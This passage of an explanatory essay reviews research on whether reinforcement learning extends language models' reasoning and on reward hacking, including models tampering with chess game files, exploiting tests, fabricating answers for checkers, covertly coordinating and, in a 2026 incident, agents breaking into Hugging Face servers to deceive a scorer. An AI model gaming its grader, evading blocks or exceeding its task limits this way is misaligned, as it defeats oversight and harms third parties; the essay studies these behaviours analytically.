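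In other tasks, guessing can reverse the result. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the largest set of non-overlapping activities in a timetable. The model had to report both the set and its size, but they rewarded only the correct size. The size was never more than 16, so the base model hit on the right number for nearly every problem within 256 attempts, and the trained model did slightly worse. When Alam and Rastogi counted only answers with the exact set, the trained model solved 64 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts and the base model 14 per cent. Training therefore seems to have greatly extended the model's abilities when judged by the set, but to have narrowed them when judged by the size alone.

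Their second task, finding the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers, gave the opposite result. Training made the reported length more reliable, but the trained model found the actual sequence less often than the base model. A statistical model using simple features of the list, such as its length and how often it rises, could predict the trained model's answers quite well, but not the base model's. Training had apparently taught the model a rule of thumb for estimating the sequence's length.

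The scheduling result is also less clear than it looks, because the models got better at the task but evidently not by carrying out the procedure they wrote down. The standard method first sorts the activities by finishing time, and the trained models often began their answers with what looked like a sorted list. In versions rewarded for the exact set, that list was in the right order only about 2 per cent of the time, although the models found the right set for about 60 per cent of problems in 256 attempts.

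### The evidence for a limit

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For mathematics, they used six sets of problems and models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so that no other training could explain the difference. They also tested programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models solved more once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than the trained model at k = 128.

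The gap widened with training. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems that Yue and colleagues had kept out of its training.

| Updates with GRPO | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Early in training, the loss of solutions was small and depended on the algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on these problems, and three scored very slightly above the base model at k = 256. These results are better evidence that training failed to add solutions than that it always removes them.

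Comparing the models problem by problem supports the same interpretation. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about fifty programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the base model had solved, and solved one that the base model had not.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each successive word of a text. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had perplexities as low as those of the base model's own most typical answers. This suggests that training had shifted the model towards answers it already tended to produce, but the test covered only two questions.

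A model trained instead on reasoning traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored above its base model at every k. The pass@k test can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, and a network of this size can learn to solve more problems than its base model does. However, the model learned the new solutions from a teacher that could already produce them.

Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to what the base model learned in pretraining. Pretraining makes it possible to find right answers among the vast number of possible texts, but it also restricts the search, because nearly every sampled answer follows a familiar pattern and most departures from those patterns are nonsense that earns no reward. This is the problem of low coverage again. Sampling 32 answers per question in training instead of 8 improved pass@128 slightly, but the base model still scored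 higher. Making the trained model's output more random, to match the variety of the base model's, closed only part of the gap.

### Questions gained and lost

Average scores can hide changes in which questions a model solves. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted questions by whether the base model, the trained model, both or neither solved them at least once. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and between 1,024 and 16,384 in most other subjects. They tested OLMo, the smallest model in the table, only on mathematics, with 256 attempts per question.

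| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| ProRL, 1.5B (second version) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Sampling alone produces some of these changes, since a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average will fail all 8,192 about 37 per cent of the time. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equal. A result of 16 gains and 23 losses could easily be due to chance, but 48 gains and 175 losses could not.

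Comparing gains with losses also makes discovery look rarer than it was. ProRL's base model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, so training could lose far more questions than it could gain. The trained model solved 48 of the 841 questions on which the base model had failed every time, or about one in 18. The base model might have solved some of those 48 with a few thousand more attempts, but training did sometimes reach solutions that heavy sampling had not.

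Whether ProRL kept its lead over its base model when both were given more attempts depended on the puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, where neighbouring points must get different colours, ProRL was right 96 per cent of the time on one attempt and the base model 12 per cent, but with 2,048 attempts both solved everything. On a larger version of the task and two other puzzles, ProRL kept its lead however many attempts Wu and colleagues allowed. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent on one attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 per cent and the base model 40 per cent.

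ProRL's final answers in mathematics also became much less varied, though its individual words became slightly harder to predict. Wu and colleagues measured variety with entropy, which is zero if all answers agree. The average entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, while that of the word choices rose from 0.44 to 0.52. A model can vary its wording without exploring more solutions, so a bonus for varied words may do little to help it find new ones. The base model's more varied answers also gave it more chances to guess right. After 8,192 attempts at each AIME 2024 question, it had answered 93.3 per cent correctly at least once, compared with 83.3 per cent for the first version of ProRL. That gap is only three questions and may be partly due to luck.

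Wu and colleagues tested whether training could widen the range of problems a model can solve. They trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematical dataset, one to imitate written solutions and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41 per cent and the imitating model 36. With 256 attempts, the imitating model solved 67 per cent, the base model 63 and the DAPO model 55. As in Yue and colleagues' test, training on outside examples widened the range of problems the model could solve, while training on its own attempts narrowed it.

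### Does longer training help?

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, makes the main argument against a fixed limit. They object that most studies stop reinforcement learning after a few hundred updates, before a model has time to develop new methods. They trained theirs for much longer. To keep the model exploring, they dropped questions that gave no signal, penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with the current model. They concluded that long training can lead a model to solutions outside its original range.

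The counts by Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, partly support this conclusion. ProRL gained the most questions of the models tested with thousands of attempts, but it also lost the most. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits an argument from ProRL's side of the debate that the limit appears mainly in subjects where the base model is already well trained. Yue and colleagues mostly tested such subjects. ProRL's starting model had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, so its "base" was already a reasoning model.

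Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two positions. In their theory, a model's reach first shrinks and then grows. They analyse a choice between single actions, where each action's score (the number that determines its probability) changes on average in proportion to

π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

Suppose a familiar action earns a reward of 0.5, a rare one earns 1 and a bad one earns 0, with starting probabilities of 50, 1 and 49 per cent. The average reward is 0.26. The familiar action's score rises by 0.12 units and the rare one's by only 0.007, because the model hardly ever tries it. Training therefore shifts probability mainly from the bad action to the familiar one. Once the probabilities reach 98, 1 and 1 per cent, the average reward is 0.5. The familiar action's reward now equals the average, so its score stops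 rising, while the rare action still earns more than average and slowly replaces it.

In this theory, a rare action can eventually overtake a familiar one, but only if it earns a higher reward. In RLVR every right answer earns 1, so once a model has one reliable method for a question, a second method has no advantage. Yao and colleagues justify assuming unequal rewards by pointing to small corrections that the algorithm applies when the current model differs from the one that wrote the answers, but those corrections are unrelated to the quality of a method. The theory therefore fits tasks with graded rewards better than tasks where an answer is either right or wrong.

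Measurements during training do not show the predicted order either. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 300 DAPO updates. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 70 to 73 per cent and then fell to 67. On a set of olympiad problems, it fell from 88 to 80 per cent. The number of problems lost rose from 22 to 61, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5. Three hundred updates may be too few to reach the second stage, but the finished ProRL models also lost more problems than they gained.

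Yao and colleagues suggest a practical change that does not depend on the second stage. Their variant, GRPO-N, learns only from answers that score below the group's average, which moves probability away from the model's mistakes without concentrating it on the right answers it has already found. With a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, GRPO-N matched ordinary GRPO when given one attempt per question. With 256 attempts per question, it solved 20 of the 30 questions, while GRPO and the base model each solved 14. GRPO-N also made the model's output more varied than the base model's, so some of the six extra answers could be lucky guesses.

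### Combining skills

A gain in reliability can amount to a new ability when a task has several steps. Suppose an agent has to solve five of the hard graph-colouring puzzles in a row. At the base model's success rate of 12 per cent, it would succeed about once in 40,000 tries. At ProRL's 96 per cent, it would succeed 82 per cent of the time. Training on single puzzles would have made the five-puzzle task feasible, even though a pass@k test on single puzzles would show no new solutions. This assumes that the agent already knows how to link the steps.

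*Select and Improve* (2026) tests that assumption with chains of small algebra problems, in which the answer to one part becomes the input to the next. The researchers first trained two models on examples of the individual operations and included some two-part chains for one of them. They then used reinforcement learning to train both models on chains of three to five parts. The model that had seen two-part chains learned to solve longer ones, but the other did not improve, although it could perform every operation in the chain.

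The evidence is mixed. *Select and Improve* notes that its result is in tension with an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing mathematical problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs also did better on chains of three. Rewarding the final answer gives the model indirect feedback on the first problem, since a mistake there usually makes the final answer wrong.

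When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from. This happens on hard questions, and it may also be why the chains in *Select and Improve* failed. If a model occasionally links two steps, training can reinforce that, as it reinforced the habit of checking in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiment.

### Adding exploration to training

Several recent methods change how a model samples its attempts during training. Their evaluations mostly use accuracy per attempt, which measures how efficiently a method finds useful solutions but not whether the base model could ever have found them.

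*SPARK* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) branches an attempt at the steps where the choice matters most. It first trains a model on 300 example attempts to write a marker whenever its reasoning shows uncertainty about what to do. During reinforcement learning, the program continues an attempt in two ways after each marker, up to eight finished attempts per task. Routine steps, such as opening a door, get only one continuation.

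Branching saves computation because the attempts share their early steps. Suppose a task has four critical choices and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. A tree that tries two options at every choice makes 30 choices and has a 9.5 per cent chance of containing a success. Seven separate attempts make 28 choices and have a 5.5 per cent chance. Sixteen separate attempts, the same number as the tree has endings, have a 12 per cent chance but require 64 choices. Branches from the same point also show more directly which choice made the difference.

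SPARK's tests used simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 81 per cent of household tasks of a kind not used in training, compared with 30 per cent for GRPO. On new kinds of science task, the figures were 49 and 11 per cent. SPARK also generated less text than ordinary sampling, by 7 per cent on household tasks, 47 per cent on science and 11 per cent on shopping. The improvement is large for the computation used, though the 300 examples may account for part of it. SPARK does not search as AlphaZero does, because it has no value function to estimate which branch is better.

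Another approach is to suggest different strategies across attempts. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a small language model proposes two mathematical ideas for each problem, such as the Pythagorean theorem. The program adds one of them at random to the prompt in about half of the attempts. If a suggestion raises the probability of a solution from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the expected number of attempts needed to find it falls from 1,000 to 20. An additional training term then makes the successful answers more likely when the prompt contains no suggestion.

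The table compares this method, NudgeRL, with GRPO on five sets of mathematical problems. The starting model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 40.2 per cent.

| Method | Attempts per question in training | Average pass@1 | Text processed (millions of tokens) | Training compute (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4% | 10.8 | 0.34 |
| GRPO | 16 | 47.0% | 22.0 | 0.70 |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7% | 44.7 | 1.42 |
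| GRPO | 64 | 45.1% | 87.6 | 2.79 |
| NudgeRL | 8 | 48.9% | 9.0 | 0.49 |

NudgeRL matched the best GRPO result with about a third of the computation. Sampling 64 attempts was worse than sampling 32, so simply sampling more did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues also found that randomly chosen suggestions worked better than those ranked most helpful, which suggests that the benefit comes more from variety than from good advice. In one AIME problem, the method reinforced a polygon-area formula that GRPO had sampled only once.

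Showing the model solved examples during training is a more direct form of help. On the word-sorting task where GRPO alone brought a small model to 53 per cent, Agashe and colleagues reached 76 per cent by adding such examples and phasing them out. Before training, the same model sorted only 8.7 per cent of the lists correctly with examples in the prompt. Both training runs lasted 500 updates, but the run with examples used somewhat more computation because its prompts were longer.

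*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answer as a hint. A slowly updated copy of the model receives the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The method then trains the model to predict, without the hint, the words the copy would produce given that reasoning. This lets the model learn even when all its own attempts fail. However, a model given the answer can reach it through invalid steps, which a check of the final answer would not detect.

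Shi and colleagues compared their method with GRPO after equal training time, using an 8-billion-parameter model. After one hour, their method scored 73.8 per cent on chemistry questions, against 48.0 for GRPO, and 55.1 per cent on biology, against 30.5. After ten hours, its lead had fallen to 9 points in chemistry and less than 1 in biology. On these questions, the hints mostly helped the model reach a similar level sooner. Shi and colleagues report that some of the other methods failed entirely on logic puzzles, which makes those puzzles a better test of whether hints let a model learn solutions it could not otherwise reach.

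## What exploits have reasoning models found, and did reasoning find them?

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky AI behaviour, gave language models access to a computer and told them to win against the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish played far better chess than the models, but the models could reach the files that recorded the game, and some changed the recorded position so that Stockfish was losing. Researchers call scoring well in an unintended way reward hacking or specification gaming.

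Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, tampered with the game without any hint. o1-preview tried this in about 37 per cent of its games, but few attempts led to a win. R1 tried it less often. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which do not write a reasoning trace before acting, did it only after the researchers told them ordinary play would not work.

The model may have found the exploit by reasoning. It could have looked at the files, predicted that an altered position would count as a win, and acted on the prediction. Or it may have recalled the trick, since people have edited saved games for decades and written about it online. A third possibility is that tampering with files earned rewards when the developer trained the model on tasks scored by a program, and training made the model more likely to do it again. GPT-4o had neither the reasoning trace nor this kind of training,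 so comparing it with o1-preview cannot separate the three explanations.

*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* adapted the chess game as one of four scenarios. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scenarios by far the most, often even when told not to, and o1-preview came second. Claude Opus 4 exploited them less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models don't always exploit more. This suggests that the developer's training choices matter.

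### What would tell the explanations apart?

The table lists what each explanation predicts for three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Worked out on the spot | Recalled from training text | Reinforced in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model with its reasoning switched off | The exploit becomes much rarer | Little change if the exploit is simple | Little change if the exploit is a habit |
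| Novelty of the exploit | It depends on details the model has only just seen | Older texts describe it | It resembles exploits that worked in training tasks |
| Training records | No similar exploit earned a reward | The model used the exploit before reinforcement learning | Similar exploits earned rewards and became more frequent |

The explanations can also be true together, because training can reinforce a way of reasoning. Suppose a model examines the program that checks its work in 5 per cent of its reasoning traces and exploits a flaw there in 40 per cent of those cases, or 2 per cent of all traces. If rewards in training lead it to examine the checking program in 30 per cent of traces, the exploit rate rises to 12 per cent. Switching off reasoning would remove nearly all of these exploits, although training caused the sixfold increase. Such a test shows whether the model needs its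 reasoning trace to find the exploit, but not why the model examined the checking program.

### Before and after reasoning training

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, an agent must complete several short tasks, but the file for one task is empty and a program checks only the format of the answers. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In two settings, the model must write a program that passes a set of tests, including one whose expected result is wrong. In another, a customer-service agent can withhold a rating link from angry customers.

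They compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was made by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model gamed the specification more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The 32 per cent increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' reasoning traces. The next smallest increase was 56 per cent, from DeepSeek-V3 to R1.

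The average increase was 43 per cent in the five non-coding settings and 301 per cent in the three coding settings. The larger increase in coding could mean that training reinforced exploits, since developers use many coding tasks for reinforcement learning and flawed tests can reward a wrong program. It could also mean that training taught an ordinary style of reasoning that is especially useful for finding flaws in code.

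Some of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat. The untrained models often made too little progress to reach the exploit in the more complicated settings, such as the one with the empty file. Suppose a model gets far enough to cheat in 20 per cent of runs before training and 80 per cent afterwards, and cheats in half of those runs both times. Its overall cheating rate rises from 10 to 40 per cent, an increase of 300 per cent, even though it is no more likely to cheat when it can.

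Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much each model reasoned. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort allowed 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort allowed 16,000. All six models gamed the specification more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one task in which more reasoning reduced the rate of gaming. In the sales task, for example, more reasoning led the Claude models to record fewer invalid sales, but led o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to record more.

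The researchers also switched reasoning off for the two Claude models, and both then gamed the specification at least as often as at any other setting. This is the most direct test here of whether a model needs to reason to find an exploit, and these models did not need to on these tasks. However, the researchers chose exploits that take little skill to carry out so that they could compare weak and strong models. A strategy with many dependent steps might still require a reasoning trace.

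In one run of the task with the empty file, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that an article was missing, read the checking program and then wrote a summary of the non-existent article in the required format. Its use of details from this particular checker suggests that it worked out at least part of the strategy during the run. But language models also invent missing information when no checker is involved, so the tendency to fabricate may have existed already. When the instructions allowed the agent to skip a task it could not do, the rate in this setting fell to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for every other model. Most of the models evidently fabricated an answer only when they had no approved alternative.

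The researchers had no access to the training tasks or records of the leading commercial models. They say they cannot tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training reinforced and how much from the general style of reasoning that training produces. A developer can investigate this for its own models. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes writes special code for the test cases instead of solving the problem, at least partly because reinforcement learning rewarded this. This directly supports the reinforcement explanation, but only for one short exploit.

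### Cheating on longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported in June 2025 that recent models were exploiting the scoring of realistic software tasks. Most of its examples came from o3. A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

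METR could not reliably measure the model's ability because of the cheating. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

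Both exploits depended on details of the test environment, so the model must have found those details during the task. But it could have learned the general idea of looking for hidden tests or answers from text or earlier training. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning traces. Researchers can use these to look for the moment when an exploit first appears, but not to see whether similar exploits earned rewards in training.

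The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks with explicit limits and uses another language model to look for violations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

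METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes an experiment that helps to interpret this silence. Models received clues to a problem, and they could use some of these clues only by reasoning in writing. When a model used a clue of that kind, its reasoning trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect it. If the same holds for exploits, silent cheating probably consists mostly of moves that the model can make from memory or habit, without written planning. This inference is weaker for models such as Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write before each action.

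Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents multi-step tasks with tools. The agents explicitly justified 72 per cent of their exploits in their reasoning traces. This doesn't establish that the reasoning led to the exploits, because a model with a reinforced habit might produce the justification as part of the habit.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) placed known shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks. Its judges classified 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. Agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid in their own text, and a prompt that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, the rate is better evidence of how readily agents take a nearby shortcut than of how well they search for one.

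If better reasoning were the main cause of exploits, more capable models should exploit tests more often. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds mixed results. A report by the software company Cursor found that more capable models did exploit tests more often, except among GPT models. The benchmark *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern, except among Claude models. *SpecBench*, a test of long coding tasks, found the opposite. AISI saw no clear trend and concludes that a developer's training methods strongly influence how often its models cheat. These findings cover only how often models use exploits. Rogero also argues that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits, as one would expect if better reasoning let models manage longer strategies.

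### Signs of reinforcement and of invention

Rogero describes two studies that followed models during training. Alibaba's Qwen team compared a coding agent's scores throughout training with and without a block on one form of cheating. Rogero takes the comparison as evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself. When the team blocked certain actions, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

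In the other study, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, tested whether o3 follows its instructions or its grader when the two conflict. They fine-tuned it on statements about what users, developers and the grader prefer, then observed which preferences it followed. o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this tendency had grown as its training progressed. A model with such a reinforced tendency could work out what would score well while taking a test it has never seen, without having practised a particular exploit.

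An example from Anthropic looks much more like invention. BrowseComp tests how well a model answers difficult questions by searching the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked backwards from a question to identify the test it came from, then found the protected answers online and decoded them. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen others.

Each step of this strategy depends on the one before. Guessing that it is taking a test doesn't help the model until it has identified the test, found the answers and made them readable. The model probably recalled the names and general design of well-known tests from its training text, but it had to combine that knowledge with what it found on the web. It also failed sixteen times for every two successes, which suggests that it was not repeating a well-practised routine. Reinforcement could still have contributed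 by making the model more likely to consider how a question will be scored.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

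The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a secret code, the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software system, mostly after receiving an impossible task. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

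Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they organised a search for ways to deceive the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

METR used language models to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning traces for joining the attack. An agent could give several reasons.

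| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore whatever the attack might turn up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

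About 60 per cent of the agents attacked mainly to get information about the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly to get solutions or earlier records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the limits of their task. A few declined or held back for ethical reasons, but among the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it.

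### How much planning did the agents do?

In some traces, an agent works out the consequences of an action before taking it. One agent considered interfering with the scoring of its own task, but dropped the idea after estimating that it would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might carry a 20 per cent risk of failure. A policy-gradient learner would have had to try the action many times to learn that it was a poor choice.

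The attack was less carefully planned. METR found that many agents joined in without a clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, broadly hoping to find something useful. The agent that first ran its own programs on the company's servers had reasoned about earlier attempts at its task: "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." This reasoning is closer to deliberate exploration than to a plan with a known reward at the end. Like Plan2Explore, the agent was looking for information, but its interest came from a description of the problem in words rather than from measured disagreement between networks.

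The agents also learned by trial and error. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of success but from which the others could learn about the system. One agent tested an action that might restart its environment and never reported back, and the others warned against repeating the test. An agent also wrongly predicted, from very little evidence, when the next wave of restarts would come.

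Sharing discoveries makes a long strategy much easier to find. Suppose a strategy needs four discoveries in a row, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of making the next one. A single agent would complete the strategy once in 100 million attempts, and the chance that any of 700 isolated agents succeeds is about 1 in 140,000. If the 700 agents share every discovery, only one agent has to make each discovery, and the chance of completing all four rises above 99 per cent. The message board worked like Go-Explore's archive, because an agent that arrived late could start from the furthest point any other had reached. The real attack developed in a similar way. One agent suggested searching for passwords. A second found working passwords exposed online and later gained access to files on the servers, and a third gained the ability to run programs there.

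The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not read their records, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. The agents could not easily test their belief, because the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer, and the agent was then shut down. Some agents left scripts to report to the message board when the scorer ran. One script reported the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but this did not correct the mistake. Because the agents were planning with a faulty world model, they rejected a short strategy that would have worked and pursued a very long one. During the period METR examined, they never found a general way to deceive the scorer they had imagined.

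### Which explanation fits the attack?

The agents must have worked out much of the attack while carrying it out, because it depended on the passwords they had just found, the messages of other agents and a mistaken belief about a particular scorer. Their training data cannot have described that combination, and they cannot have practised it as a whole. They probably learned many of the techniques from training text, since computer-security experts publish extensively about how intrusions work.

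Reinforcement may explain why the agents so readily looked for exploits and cooperated. METR cites a presentation in which OpenAI said its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Rogero concludes that OpenAI reinforced cooperative exploit-seeking by continuing to train the models while they were breaking into its internal systems. That is plausible, but a behaviour can occur in training without being strengthened by it. To find out, OpenAI would have to check whether the runs that used the message boards earned higher rewards than comparable runs that did not.

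The three kinds of evidence are therefore only partly available. The novelty of the attack is well documented, although METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records and warns that this analysis may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. There is no test with reasoning switched off. The investigators could not run the research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

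Training records are missing too, because the investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants future inquiries to establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. If cheating rose gradually during training and the agents that cheated received higher rewards, that would point to reinforcement. If the agents seldom cheated in training and gained nothing when they did, they would be much more likely to have worked out the strategy during the test.

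## Does planning make instrumental strategies easier to discover?

Some of OpenAI's agents appear to have worked out much of the attack on Hugging Face while carrying it out. An agent that can do this doesn't need to practise a strategy before using it.

1. Policy-gradient training can reinforce an instrumental strategy only after the agent has carried it out.
2. An agent that doesn't plan will seldom carry out a long one by chance.
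3. A planner can infer from its model that the strategy would pay, without having tried it.
4. Limited exploration therefore protects less against planners than against agents that learn by trial and error.

Suppose an agent receives 1 unit of reward per step from ordinary work. It could instead spend ten steps without reward gaining access to more computers, after which it would receive 1.5 units per step. If it has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the right action at each of the ten steps, it completes the sequence about once in 10 billion attempts. Training on ordinary work makes the sequence even less likely.

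A planner with an accurate model can compare ordinary work with the instrumental strategy before trying either. Over 100 steps, ordinary work earns 100 units and the strategy earns 135. Over 20 steps, work earns 20 and the strategy earns 15. The two earn the same over 30 steps, so a planner will choose the strategy only if it looks more than 30 steps ahead.

Planning can help even when the model is fairly inaccurate. If the model identifies the right action 90 per cent of the time at each step, about one attempt in three succeeds, which is more than enough for policy-gradient training to reinforce the strategy. Planning may therefore matter most for reaching the first success, after which ordinary training can make the policy use the strategy routinely.

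### What the model has to contain

Ordinary training can already find instrumental strategies that are short or that people have often written about. The argument for planning therefore applies mainly to strategies that are both long and unfamiliar.

Whether planning finds an instrumental strategy depends as much on what the planner's model contains as on how far the planner searches. AlphaZero's model contains only the board and the rules, so no amount of search can discover that editing the record of the game would also produce a win. That strategy was available to the language models that tampered with their chess games because their knowledge covered files as well as chess. MuZero had to learn its model from its own play, and in Montezuma's Revenge that model contained no reward to plan towards.

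A model learned from human text covers computers, companies, money and the people who run tests, so it includes much of what instrumental strategies use. It can also be wrong about these things. The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose the wrong strategy because they had a mistaken belief about their scorer.

### Does training produce an agent that pursues reward?

A planner looks for instrumental strategies only to serve some goal. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents whose goal is reward itself, although many writers on AI risk expected that goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

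One of Turner's examples is an AI that puts away trash. A person presses a button whenever the AI drops trash into a can, and each press triggers a training update that strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Later the AI learns that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button itself, since earlier updates strengthened only decisions about trash.

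This argument depends heavily on limited exploration. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for instance, works back from a distant reward, as the planner did in the twenty-step task. With such a guarantee, an agent would eventually cross the world to take a drug if the drug were rewarding enough. Turner replies that the conditions for these theorems don't hold in reality, because an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. A real agent will leave many actions untried, and pressing its own reward button may be one of them.

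This reply is much weaker against a planner, which can run value iteration inside a model without travelling anywhere. If the model predicts a large reward at the end of the journey and the planner chooses actions by predicted reward, a lack of exploration will not stop it from making the journey. In 2023 Turner added a note to the essay saying it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

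Turner also answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If the rewarded goal is also the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects, so selection alone can't establish whether the agent will pursue reward or red objects. This argument holds as long as reward and goal coincide. But if a faulty grading program accepts a particular kind of wrong answer in 5 per cent of tasks, an agent that aims to get its answers accepted can outscore one that aims at right answers, and training will favour it.

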